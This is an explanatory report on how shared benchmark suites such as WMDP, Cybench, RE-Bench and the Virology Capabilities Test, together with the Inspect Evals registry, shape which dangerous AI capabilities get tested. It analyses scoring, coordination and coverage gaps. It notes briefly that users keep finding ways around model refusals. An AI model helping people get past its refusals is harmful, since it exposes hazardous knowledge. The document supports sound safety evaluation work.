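# How shared benchmark suites decide which AI capabilities get tested

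## How shared tests coordinate evaluators without an agreement

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models to find out what they can do and how they behave. Much of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Different organisations use the same few benchmarks without having agreed to do so. This saves a great deal of effort, but if none of the popular benchmarks covers a particular danger, every organisation can miss it at once.

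*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking in machine learning to the years after the funding slump of the 1980s, when government funders wanted a better measure of what their grants had produced. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA, the US military's research agency, with making the practice a norm. The classic benchmark consists of a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Tests of today's language models usually omit the training portion because the models are already trained.

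A task suite is a group of related tasks released together, often with the software needed to run them. Well-known suites include WMDP (questions about hazardous knowledge), Cybench (hacking exercises) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering). An evaluation registry is a public collection or index where anyone can find many evaluations and run them in a common format.

Some of these tests are dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, a capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not enough by itself. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not supply the centrifuges needed to do it.

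Every score also depends on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget used to draw out a model's best performance. A model that fails a task after one badly worded prompt may pass it with a better prompt and ten tries, so a low score may reflect poor elicitation rather than a weak model.

### Who runs the tests

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models and publish the results in system cards, reports that describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many have promised to do so. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists such promises in the companies' safety frameworks (published policies on which risks they assess and what results trigger safeguards), in voluntary commitments to the White House, and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

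Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). The other evaluators are independent organisations such as METR and Apollo. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user and depended on the companies' goodwill for anything more. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) also stresses that developers decide who sees a model and in what form.

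A group with little money and a short deadline will find it hard to avoid using a public benchmark. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from US CAISI's parent agency, NIST, recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

### From a published test to an expected one

De facto coordination means that organisations converge on the same choices without agreeing to. With benchmarks, it starts when one group does the hard work of writing a test. A good test of biological or hacking skill can require subject experts, access to advanced models and sometimes sensitive information, but running a copy takes far less. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, which introduces UK AISI's registry, Allaire recalls that tests of AI agents used to be slow and complicated to set up. The registry reduced the job to a single command.

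Each group that runs a test and publishes its scores makes the test more useful to the next group, which can use those scores to check whether its own setup works. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document advises them to begin by surveying public benchmarks and to consider whether others have already reported results. It also warns that a hosting company may serve a degraded version of a model, and suggests checking early runs against published scores, which is possible only if others have already run the same test.

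Economists call this a network effect: each new user raises the value of a product to the others. A toy formula shows how strong it can be. Let an evaluator's net benefit from a test be

$$U = v + bn - c,$$

where $v$ is what the test would teach, $n$ is the number of earlier published results, $b$ is the benefit of each one, and $c$ is the cost. Suppose a new test would teach 10 units' worth and cost 6 to build. Its net benefit is 4. An older test teaches only 6, but it costs 1 to run and comes with three published results worth 1 each, for a net benefit of 8. The evaluator picks the older test, and the next evaluator finds it worth 9. The more informative test loses by a growing margin, though everyone has chosen well.

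Eventually, past use of a benchmark becomes a reason to use it again. Allaire's team included in the registry most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of how tests become too easy, took from developers' reports only the benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them. Both choices are reasonable, and both give more attention to tests that already had it. By this stage, a developer may have to explain leaving out a famous test, but not leaving out one that no one has written.

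### Focal points and the formal alternative

The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar kind of convergence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an option prominent enough that each person expects the other to pick it. A famous benchmark is prominent in the same way, so each evaluator expects others to use it.

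Evaluators differ from Schelling's strangers, who gain nothing unless they make the same choice. Evaluators gain something from using the same tests, but the public that relies on them also needs them to test different capabilities. Unlike the strangers, evaluators can talk to each other, and no rule keeps them from dividing up the work.

A benchmark that everyone uses resembles what economists call a de facto standard, a convention that people follow although nothing requires it. Such standards are hard to replace. Once most evaluators report the same test, anyone who switches alone loses the ability to compare results and gains little in return, so a test can keep its early lead after the reasons for it are gone. The test may have been written to support an academic paper, and it can become a standard without anyone checking whether it suits that role.

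Some proposals would instead divide the work formally. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes four ways to produce a test: a government institute builds it, an institute builds it with contractors, a funder pays a third party, or an AI company builds it. It proposes nine criteria for choosing among them, including the need for classified information, the urgency of the risk, the developer's incentives and the model access required. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further and would stop companies from choosing who tests them. Companies would have to pay into a separately governed fund, which would select and pay evaluators according to their competence.

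Under either proposal, an identifiable body would see the whole list of assignments and could notice a gap, whereas nobody has the job of keeping that list under de facto coordination. A committee could still overlook a risk, and Thurnherr and colleagues accept that heavy government involvement may make testing less efficient.

### Coverage as a grid

Coverage is the set of risks and capabilities that at least one test addresses. A grid can show coverage, with a row for each risk or capability and a column for each kind of test. The columns might include question sets, tasks for AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. An empty row is a blind spot, a risk or capability that the tests in use would not reveal.

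A new model's developer, two government institutes and two independent groups might each have six weeks to evaluate the model. In this example, ready-made suites exist for biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research, and each takes two weeks to run properly. No suite exists for mass manipulation, and building one would take all six weeks. Each evaluator chooses three results that readers will recognise over one that nobody can compare to anything. The grid then shows how many evaluators ran a test in each cell.

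| Risk | Question set | Agent tasks | Uplift study |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biological weapons | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyberattack | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Mass manipulation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifteen test runs have filled only three of the twelve cells, and the bottom row, manipulation, is empty. A reviewer reading any one evaluator's report would not find a mistake in it. If one evaluator had spent its six weeks on manipulation instead, the group would have lost one of the five runs in each of the other rows and gained its only evidence about manipulation.

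The example depends on all five testing the same model. If each had tested a different one, all five tests would have been necessary, since one model's score is no evidence about another's. Some repetition on a single model is also useful because a second run can expose an error in the first, but a fifth run is harder to justify.

Having test results for a risk does not settle how serious the risk is, either. CSIS's account of biological risk includes three kinds of evidence that point in different directions. Leading models beat expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. In a study of written work, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people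 completed a multistage procedure. Someone who saw only the biology and chemistry test results would be much more alarmed than someone who saw only the laboratory trial.

### A precedent in machine-learning research

Koch and colleagues measured this kind of convergence in ordinary machine-learning research. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use, and followed 133 research tasks, such as image generation, from 2015 to 2020. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the statistic that economists use for income inequality:

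$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $x_i$. Zero means papers use all datasets equally, and values near 1 mean nearly all use goes to a single dataset. The researchers multiplied the result by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples.

By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A field with five datasets would have the same coefficient if papers used one of them 17 times and the other four twice each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. Across the whole catalogue, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses.

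In most fields, researchers had created more datasets for their own task than they had borrowed from other tasks, but they used the borrowed ones more, so a shortage of tests does not explain the pattern. Only 7.49% of image-generation papers evaluated their systems on datasets made for image generation. In face recognition, a few datasets dominated, and the creators of two later withdrew them.

Koch and colleagues do not treat all of this as a failure, because a field has to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it measures anything, and large datasets cost more than most groups can afford. The study is also an imperfect guide to AI safety testing. It ends before chatbots became widespread, and the trend was weaker for language tasks, where even its direction varied somewhat with the statistical model. The researchers it covers were mostly competing for high scores,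 while safety evaluators are looking for problems. The mechanism that carries over to safety testing is that people kept choosing established tests when new ones were available.

### What later studies found

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarking helped narrow AI research to ever-larger deep learning models. A related history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a loop in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where large neural networks excelled. Because those networks were also hard to interpret, researchers found it harder to judge them by anything except the benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises the downside Koch and Peterson see, which is that rival methods, such as support vector machines, faded quickly after about 2014. How much benchmarks contributed to that decline is uncertain,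 since deep learning also worked better on many practical problems.

The closest successor to the 2021 study is *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025). It scored language-model benchmarks by academic citations and popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, then divided the credit among their authors' institutions. Three of 424 institutions held nearly half the credit. The leading one had about 31%, whereas the most prolific maker of models made only 17% of them. These shares are safer to rely on than the 2025 paper's headline Gini coefficient, which is 0.89 in the abstract and 0.675 in a later table.

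However, a benchmark's fame doesn't reliably indicate how much it is used. When Cebrian and colleagues compared their top 20 benchmarks with the core tests in HELM, a curated collection from Stanford, they found only three in common. People who assemble a collection for breadth may choose quite different tests from the best-known ones.

The same researchers also simulated the process. At each step an evaluator either publishes a new benchmark, with probability $\gamma$, or picks an existing one with probability

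$$P_i \propto A_i^{1.5}e^{-\beta O_i},$$

where $A_i$ is the benchmark's accumulated popularity, $O_i$ grows with recent reuse, and $\beta$ sets how strongly evaluators avoid an overused test. With almost no new benchmarks, one came to dominate however large the penalty for overuse. With a trickle of new ones, concentration collapsed. The trickle is suspiciously thin, though: the reported threshold of about one in 10,000 amounts to roughly one new benchmark in a run of 10,000 steps.

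The actual supply of benchmarks has been much larger. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) reports that submissions to the benchmark track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 252 in 2021 to 1,820 in 2024. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that concentration among benchmarks fell by about 14% a year over their sample, but could not distinguish that decline from no change.

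## What WMDP, Cybench, RE-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test measure

Tests for dangerous capabilities often use four suites: WMDP, Cybench, RE-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory troubleshooting. The suites differ in purpose and in the compromises made in their design. These differences matter more now that developers treat the scores as evidence about severe risks.

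### WMDP

A consortium that included the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio spent more than $200,000 developing the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that existing tests of hazardous capabilities were private and covered only a few routes to harm, so outside researchers could not use them to look for remedies.

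The WMDP paper focuses on unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. Developers mostly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. If the dangerous knowledge has been removed, getting around a refusal doesn't expose it. To compare unlearning methods, researchers needed a public test on which a successful method would lower the score.

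Every WMDP question has four options, one of them correct. In one sample biology question, the model has to pick which of four mutations often appears as a virus adapts to cell culture. The current version contains 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to *WMDP*, the benchmark's page in the Inspect Evals registry. Li and colleagues also describe a longer version with 4,157 questions: 2,225 on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. Almost half of its cybersecurity questions require the model to interpret program code or network traffic, which takes some reasoning as well as memory.

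WMDP is meant to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it, so its questions cover closely related material, such as a precursor technique or one component of an attack. Subject experts removed any question they considered sensitive, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the collection for compliance with US export controls.

Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions were a fair proxy by testing two open models on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive. The models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence, but it covers only one subject and two models, neither of which was among the strongest of its time.

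A WMDP score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing earns 25%. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

A score of 40% therefore corresponds to knowing a fifth of the answers. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 81.6% on biology, 59.7% on chemistry and 51.8% on cybersecurity. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 2026 scores of 90.0%, 85.3% and 90.1%. By the formula, the leading model in each comparison knew about 36% of the cybersecurity answers in 2024 and about 87% in 2026.

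Li and colleagues also used the benchmark for its second purpose, with an unlearning method of their own. It retrains a model to reduce a combined penalty,

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where the first term pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice, the second discourages changes on ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. On a model named Yi-34B, the method cut the WMDP biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, which is close to guessing. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%.

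The removal also affected ordinary academic knowledge. The same model's score fell from 56.6% to 27.7% on MMLU's virology questions and from 84% to 46% on its computer security questions. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, further training on cybersecurity text restored the lost knowledge. A low WMDP score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe if anyone can download and retrain it.

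The WMDP paper gives no human score. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and found that several matched or exceeded experts on WMDP's biology questions. That comparison does not cover WMDP's chemistry or cybersecurity questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a score of 90% on those is better than a professional would get.

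Li and colleagues intended low WMDP scores to be more informative than high ones. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. Leading models now score around 90%, so WMDP can no longer show that they lack this knowledge, and their high scores don't establish whether they are dangerous.

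Many of WMDP's biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may have memorised an answer without understanding it. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model would volunteer useful advice to someone who didn't already know what to ask. Li and colleagues suggested that human experts examine a model more closely if it scores high, and warned that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

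### Cybench

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University built Cybench as an open, professional-level test that policymakers and researchers could use to track what AI agents can do. They noted that UK AISI and OpenAI already tested models on hacking competitions, but that nobody else could run those tests. The public alternatives drew on contests for school or university students.

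Cybench contains 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a competitor finds a weakness in a computer system and exploits it to obtain a secret string, called the flag. The challenges include breaking faulty encryption, attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. An AI agent receives a description and some files, then runs commands on a Linux machine and reads the output until it submits an answer or runs out of steps. A program checks the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work.

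The MOTP challenge, for example, is a website with a one-time password system. Its source files reveal a username and password, and a programming mistake lets an attacker skip the one-time password. An agent has to notice both problems and use them together.

Most of the challenges were too hard for the models of 2024, so the researchers added subtasks that break each challenge into steps. For MOTP, the agent must answer five questions, starting with which file exposes the login details and which file contains the programming mistake, and ending with the flag. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of the five correctly, including the last. It scored 4/5 on subtask performance, which gives partial credit, and 1 on subtask-guided performance, which counts only the flag. Unguided performance, the headline score, comes from a separate run without the intermediate questions.

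The top model differed by score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest unguided performance, solving 17.5% of challenges, or seven of the 40. GPT-4o had the highest subtask-guided performance, also 17.5%. o1-preview solved only 10% of challenges unguided but had the highest subtask performance, 46.8%.

The elicitation was modest by current standards. Each agent had one attempt of at most 15 steps, and its memory held only its last three exchanges with the machine. In a further experiment with three attempts, Zhang and colleagues gave the two strongest models a more flexible way to type commands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%, so a setup that suits one model can understate another's ability.

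Cybench's human baseline is the first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team in the original competition took to solve a challenge. It ranges from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 it predicted the models' results well. Without subtasks, they solved most challenges with a first-solve time of up to 11 minutes and none that had taken longer. Models have since reached 100%, although answers to some challenges have leaked.

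First-solve time measures the difficulty of a challenge rather than the ability of a typical professional, because it is the quickest team's time and depends on who entered the competition. Cybench also has no human success rate to compare with a model's score, so a model that solves half of the 40 challenges might be far better or far worse at them than an average security engineer.

The version of *Cybench* that evaluators now download, from Inspect Evals, differs slightly from the original. It contains 39 challenges because the maintainers removed one, MOTP, in March 2026 over a software licence. It reports the proportion of challenges solved, without the partial credit that the Stanford team designed.

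Zhang and colleagues argue that well-chosen challenges are effective proxies for real hacking, but they acknowledge that each one usually isolates a single skill. Real attackers may have to chain several weaknesses together. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) suggests how much this matters. The company used its own challenges rather than Cybench and allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that tested individual skills, but none of 13 newer ones that simulated complete attacks in several stages. A high score on isolated challenges would not have revealed that gap, though stronger models may have closed it since.

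### RE-Bench

METR, an independent evaluator, built RE-Bench out of concern that AI could speed up its own development. The benchmark compares AI agents with human experts at research engineering, the work of training and improving AI models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) places RE-Bench among several tests of AI's ability to do AI research and development. SWE-bench uses real software faults, MLE-bench uses data-science competitions, and PaperBench requires an agent to reproduce published research. RE-Bench is closer to the daily work of a leading AI company, and it compares agents directly with humans.

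RE-Bench has seven environments. In each, the agent starts with working but mediocre code and tries to improve a measurable result before time runs out. In one environment it speeds up a program that trains a language model, and in another it runs small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. Human experts made eight-hour attempts under the same rules.

Most hacking challenges are either solved or unsolved, but research code can be somewhat better or much better. RE-Bench therefore uses a continuous score, which it normalises so that different tasks share a scale:

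$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{reference}} - x_{\text{start}}}.$$

Here $x$ is the agent's result, $x_{\text{start}}$ is the result of the starting code, and $x_{\text{reference}}$ is the result of a solution that a human expert wrote beforehand. With invented numbers, suppose the task is to reduce a model's prediction error. The starting code gives an error of 5, the reference solution gives 3, and the agent reaches 3.5. Its score is

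$$\frac{3.5-5}{3-5}=0.75.$$

The agent has achieved three-quarters of the reference solution's improvement. If it had reduced the error to 2.6, it would have scored 1.2. A score of 1 means that the agent matched the reference solution, and is neither the maximum score nor the human experts' average.

The final score also depends on how evaluators combine repeated attempts. Google DeepMind gives an agent 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts, and counts the best one. To estimate that best score, its evaluators run 24 attempts, repeatedly draw random samples of 16, and record the highest score in each sample.

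This can make a large difference. Suppose one of an agent's 24 attempts scores 0.75 and the others score 0. If the evaluators draw samples with replacement, as is usual in this method, about half of the samples will contain the successful attempt. The average of the samples' highest scores will be about 0.37, while the average of all 24 attempts is 0.03.

Counting the best attempt is reasonable when an agent can see its own scores, because a user could run it many times and keep the best result. The agent cannot see its score in the environment about predicting training settings, so Google DeepMind uses the average there. A single eight-hour human attempt still differs from 16 short AI attempts, even if the total time is adjusted, because someone who works for eight hours can learn from the first two.

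In early results, agents from late 2024 stopped improving after about two hours, while human experts kept making progress, according to CodeSOTA's benchmark catalogue entry *RE-Bench*. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the others. Its overall score remained well below the level at which the company would raise an alert. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported gains in machine-learning research for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave few details.

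RE-Bench leaves out much of what researchers do. Its tasks have clear goals and take hours rather than months, and most give the agent quick numerical feedback. None requires deciding which question is worth studying. Google DeepMind accepts that RE-Bench covers a narrow part of research, and infers only that a model with low scores is unlikely to accelerate AI progress much.

A high score would be weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion, because a model might excel at well-defined improvements and still be a poor researcher. The sample is also small. Google DeepMind leaves out two of the seven environments because they need internet access, so a large gain on one of the remaining five can noticeably shift its average.

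### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed VCT with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. They wanted to measure practical knowledge, including what people learn at the laboratory bench and rarely write down. Earlier biology tests, including WMDP, focused more on facts found in published papers.

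The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions. A typical one describes an experiment, often with a photograph or other image, and the model must work out what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio says the questions focus on virology methods that could be used for both good and harm. They exclude general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. A high score is therefore evidence that a model is skilled in a sensitive field, but not that it knows how to make a weapon.

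The scoring is unusually strict. A question may have several correct answers, and the model must select all of them without selecting a wrong one. Take a question with five statements, each of which could be true or false. There are 32 possible combinations, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time. Someone who judges each statement correctly with a probability of 75%, independently of the others, gets the whole question right with a probability of

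$$0.75^5 \approx 0.24.$$

This helps explain why expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, a figure reported in the newsletter *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*. That score does not mean they got nearly four-fifths of the individual statements wrong. The same arithmetic exaggerates differences between strong performers. If accuracy on each statement rises from 75% to 90%, the score on the whole question rises from 24% to 59%.

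Each expert who took the Virology Capabilities Test answered a selection of its questions, which the organisers tried to match to that person's field. OpenAI's o3, which scored 43.8% in 2025, beat 94% of the virologists on the questions in their own specialities. This is fairer than comparing a specialist in one family of viruses with a model on the whole test. But a person's score on part of the test is less certain than the score of a model that took all of it many times.

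Newer models have scored higher. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. SpaceXAI lists 67.4% for Grok 4.6. These results do not establish that Grok 4.6 is better at virology, because different organisations ran the tests and may have used different settings. SecureBio also has a text-only version of VCT, so two scores labelled VCT may come from different versions of the test.

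VCT tests the advice a model gives, but laboratory work also takes equipment, materials and manual skill. In the laboratory trial described earlier, models that did well on written tests gave participants no significant benefit. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro told Google DeepMind they thought the model could save trained users time but offered little to less trained ones, and sometimes hindered them. People may need some expertise to ask a good question and recognise a bad answer. VCT cannot detect that problem because its questions already describe the experiment clearly and list possible answers.

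### LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench, released in 2024, measures how well AI systems can help with ordinary biology research. Its tasks include finding facts in papers, reading figures, correcting laboratory protocols and planning how to copy a piece of DNA. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) write in *LABBench2* that they compromised in the original design by using multiple-choice answers, which made marking easier, and that they gave the model the relevant figure instead of making it search through a paper.

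Models now beat the human baseline on the DNA-copying questions, although Laurent and colleagues repeat an earlier warning about how they obtained that baseline. Grok 4.6 scores 80.7% on a selection of the practical items. LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require the model to write its own answer or find the source material itself. Models score between 26 and 46 percentage points lower on it than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench. This drop shows that success on LAB-Bench is weak evidence of success on more realistic versions of the work. Because the questions differ as well as the format, the drop does not show how much of the old score came from multiple choice.

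Evaluators have also altered LAB-Bench. OpenAI made a version of the protocol questions without answer options, and SpaceXAI reports a similar test separately. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the score on the practical multiple-choice items rose from 71.1% to 80.7%, while the score on the open-ended protocol questions fell from 87.0% to 79.6%. Either result alone would give the wrong impression of how the model had changed.

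### From original purpose to later use

All of these suites are now used for purposes beyond the ones their designers emphasised. The change is clearest for LAB-Bench, which Laurent and colleagues designed to help people build better scientific tools. SpaceXAI groups it with WMDP and VCT as tests whose results it compares with the danger thresholds in its safety framework. This is partly justified, because the skills of a good laboratory assistant could also help an attacker. But a higher score on LAB-Bench mostly benefits biologists, and the benchmark does not separate that benefit from the danger.

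The same test can also support opposite conclusions. In 2025 AI Frontiers argued from the first VCT results that public AI systems risked turning amateurs into capable attackers. SpaceXAI reports a much higher VCT score for Grok 4.6, about three times the expert average, yet concludes from its group of tests that the model offers limited practical help even to a trained person. VCT cannot settle this disagreement because it measures only what a model can answer, while both conclusions concern what people could accomplish with the model. Settling it would require evidence about users, such as a laboratory trial, and an argument about where a would-be attacker normally gets stuck.

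Google DeepMind is more explicit about this step. It describes the information in multiple-choice tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm. It combines the scores with open-ended questions, expert attempts to extract dangerous help, and evidence from a laboratory trial, so a high VCT score can prompt further investigation without deciding the result.

Other users have adopted a test partly because it is already common. The website TakeOverBench, which tracks AI risks, has a page called *Biological weapons development* that uses VCT scores to track that risk. The site's maintainers say they chose VCT because major developers share it through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which makes it closer to an agreed standard than the alternatives. That is a sensible reason if the aim is to compare companies, but it has no bearing on whether troubleshooting questions are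 a good measure of progress towards a biological weapon. A visitor who sees a rising line under the page's title could easily assume that it shows such progress.

Cybench has changed less. Its designers always meant it to inform decisions about risk, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 System Card* lists it as one of several cyber evaluations. RE-Bench also remains close to its original subject, but Google DeepMind now uses its comparison with human experts as a warning sign for the acceleration of AI research as a whole.

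| Suite | Original purpose | Conclusion later users drew |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Estimate hazardous knowledge and compare unlearning methods | SpaceXAI: as part of a group of tests, evidence that a model gives trained people limited help |
| Cybench | Provide an open, professional-level hacking test for AI agents | Anthropic: one indicator of a new model's cyber capability |
| RE-Bench | Compare AI agents with human experts at research engineering | Google DeepMind: low scores make it unlikely that a model will greatly accelerate AI progress |
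| VCT | Measure practical troubleshooting in virology | AI Frontiers: public models could turn amateurs into capable attackers |
| LAB-Bench | Measure how useful AI is for biology research | SpaceXAI: as part of the same group, evidence about whether a model has reached a danger threshold |

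## How the Inspect Evals registry makes some tests easy to run

Anyone with a suitable computer and access to a model can start WMDP, Cybench or LAB-Bench with one command, because all three are in Inspect Evals, the registry UK AISI helped found. RE-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test are not on UK AISI's public list, so evaluators have to obtain and set up each one separately. This difference in convenience could affect which tests people run, even though it has little to do with which are more informative.

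### Inspect and Inspect Evals

Inspect is software for building and running evaluations. Husain (2025) writes in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* that JJ Allaire, founder of the software company RStudio, developed it during a sabbatical at UK AISI. The institute released it in May 2024.

An Inspect task has a dataset of questions or assignments, a solver (the procedure that produces an answer) and a scorer that marks the answer. The solver can be a single prompt or an agent that runs commands. UK AISI also provides sandboxes, closed-off environments where a model can run code without damaging the evaluator's machine.

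Inspect Evals is a collection of tests written for the Inspect software, but it is run by a different team from the one that runs Inspect. The collection's head of technology explained this in a comment on *fit testing ai benchmarking*, a blog post by a contributor named Declan, and admitted that the structure was "pretty confusing". The distinction matters when counting users. Apollo Research, an evaluator, announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it would replace its in-house framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicated work. Apollo planned to build new evaluations with the software, so its decision doesn't show that it runs the tests in the collection.

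### From a paper to a command

Researchers who publish a benchmark often release data and code but omit details that others need, such as the exact model settings. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers turned these releases into working Inspect tasks. One project manager supervised five to ten engineers for five weeks. Each engineer wrote a plan covering the test's scope, method and scoring, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan. The engineer then wrote the code, and pairs of volunteers checked each other's work on part of the data.

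The new copy also had to reproduce a known score to within 5%. Running a whole benchmark can be expensive, so contributors often used a random sample, limited to $100 of spending or 10–20% of the data.

A small sample makes this a rough check. Suppose a model truly scores 60% on a test with 400 questions, and a contributor runs 40 of them. The standard error of the sample score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{40}} \approx 0.077,$$

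or nearly eight percentage points. If the maintainers allow a difference of five points, a perfect copy will fail about 40% of the time, while a copy with a modest error can easily pass. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling adds noise and can miss rare but important cases.

After the maintainers accept a test, running it takes a command such as this:

`inspect eval inspect_evals/cybench --model openai/gpt-5-nano`

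Inspect then loads the challenges, prepares the sandboxes, gives each challenge to the model and scores the results. To test a different model, the evaluator changes the model name at the end. Some tests need extra installation steps first. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends 100 GB of free disk space, and a few agent tests need up to 32 GB of memory.

The command runs a test but doesn't ensure that a model performs as well as it can. Abbas and colleagues compared models without special prompts or agent setups because the best setup varies from model to model. This treats the models consistently but can understate their abilities.

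### Growth, upkeep and the 2025 shortfall

Inspect Evals began in 2024 as a few examples showing what Inspect could do. UK AISI built it with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, and officially launched it that November with dozens of tests. The collection had more than 70 tests by mid-2025, more than 90 by September and more than 120 by May 2026. UK AISI paid for development and maintenance, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer programme.

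All of these tests need maintenance because the outside software they depend on changes, users find faults, and contributors send in code that needs review. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, which had managed the collection under contract since January, published an appeal for money. It had asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. Budget constraints and a new requirement to pay VAT out of the contract left it with £53,000 for three months, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. Each full-time worker would have had to maintain at least 75 tests.

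Arcadia expected to have at most two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer bug reports and code submissions promptly. It also wanted spare capacity because prominent users sometimes needed help within about a day. Donors on the funding site Manifund gave Arcadia the $50,000 it requested to cover the gap. Two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, said a larger funder should take over in the long term.

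This shortage could have delayed testing at several organisations at once. In its appeal, Arcadia listed UK AISI, US CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND as users. By November 2026 Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, was maintaining the collection.

### From reviewed code to a register of pointers

Until 8 May 2026, contributors submitted code to a single shared repository. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons for ending this practice. Tests in one package can need incompatible versions of the same outside software, so updating one test may break another. The maintainers also found that reviewing every submission thoroughly took too much work and discouraged contributors.

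Developers of new tests now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. The file specifies a version of the code, so later changes do not silently alter what users run. The maintainers took the idea from other software catalogues that had similar problems, including Docker Official Images.

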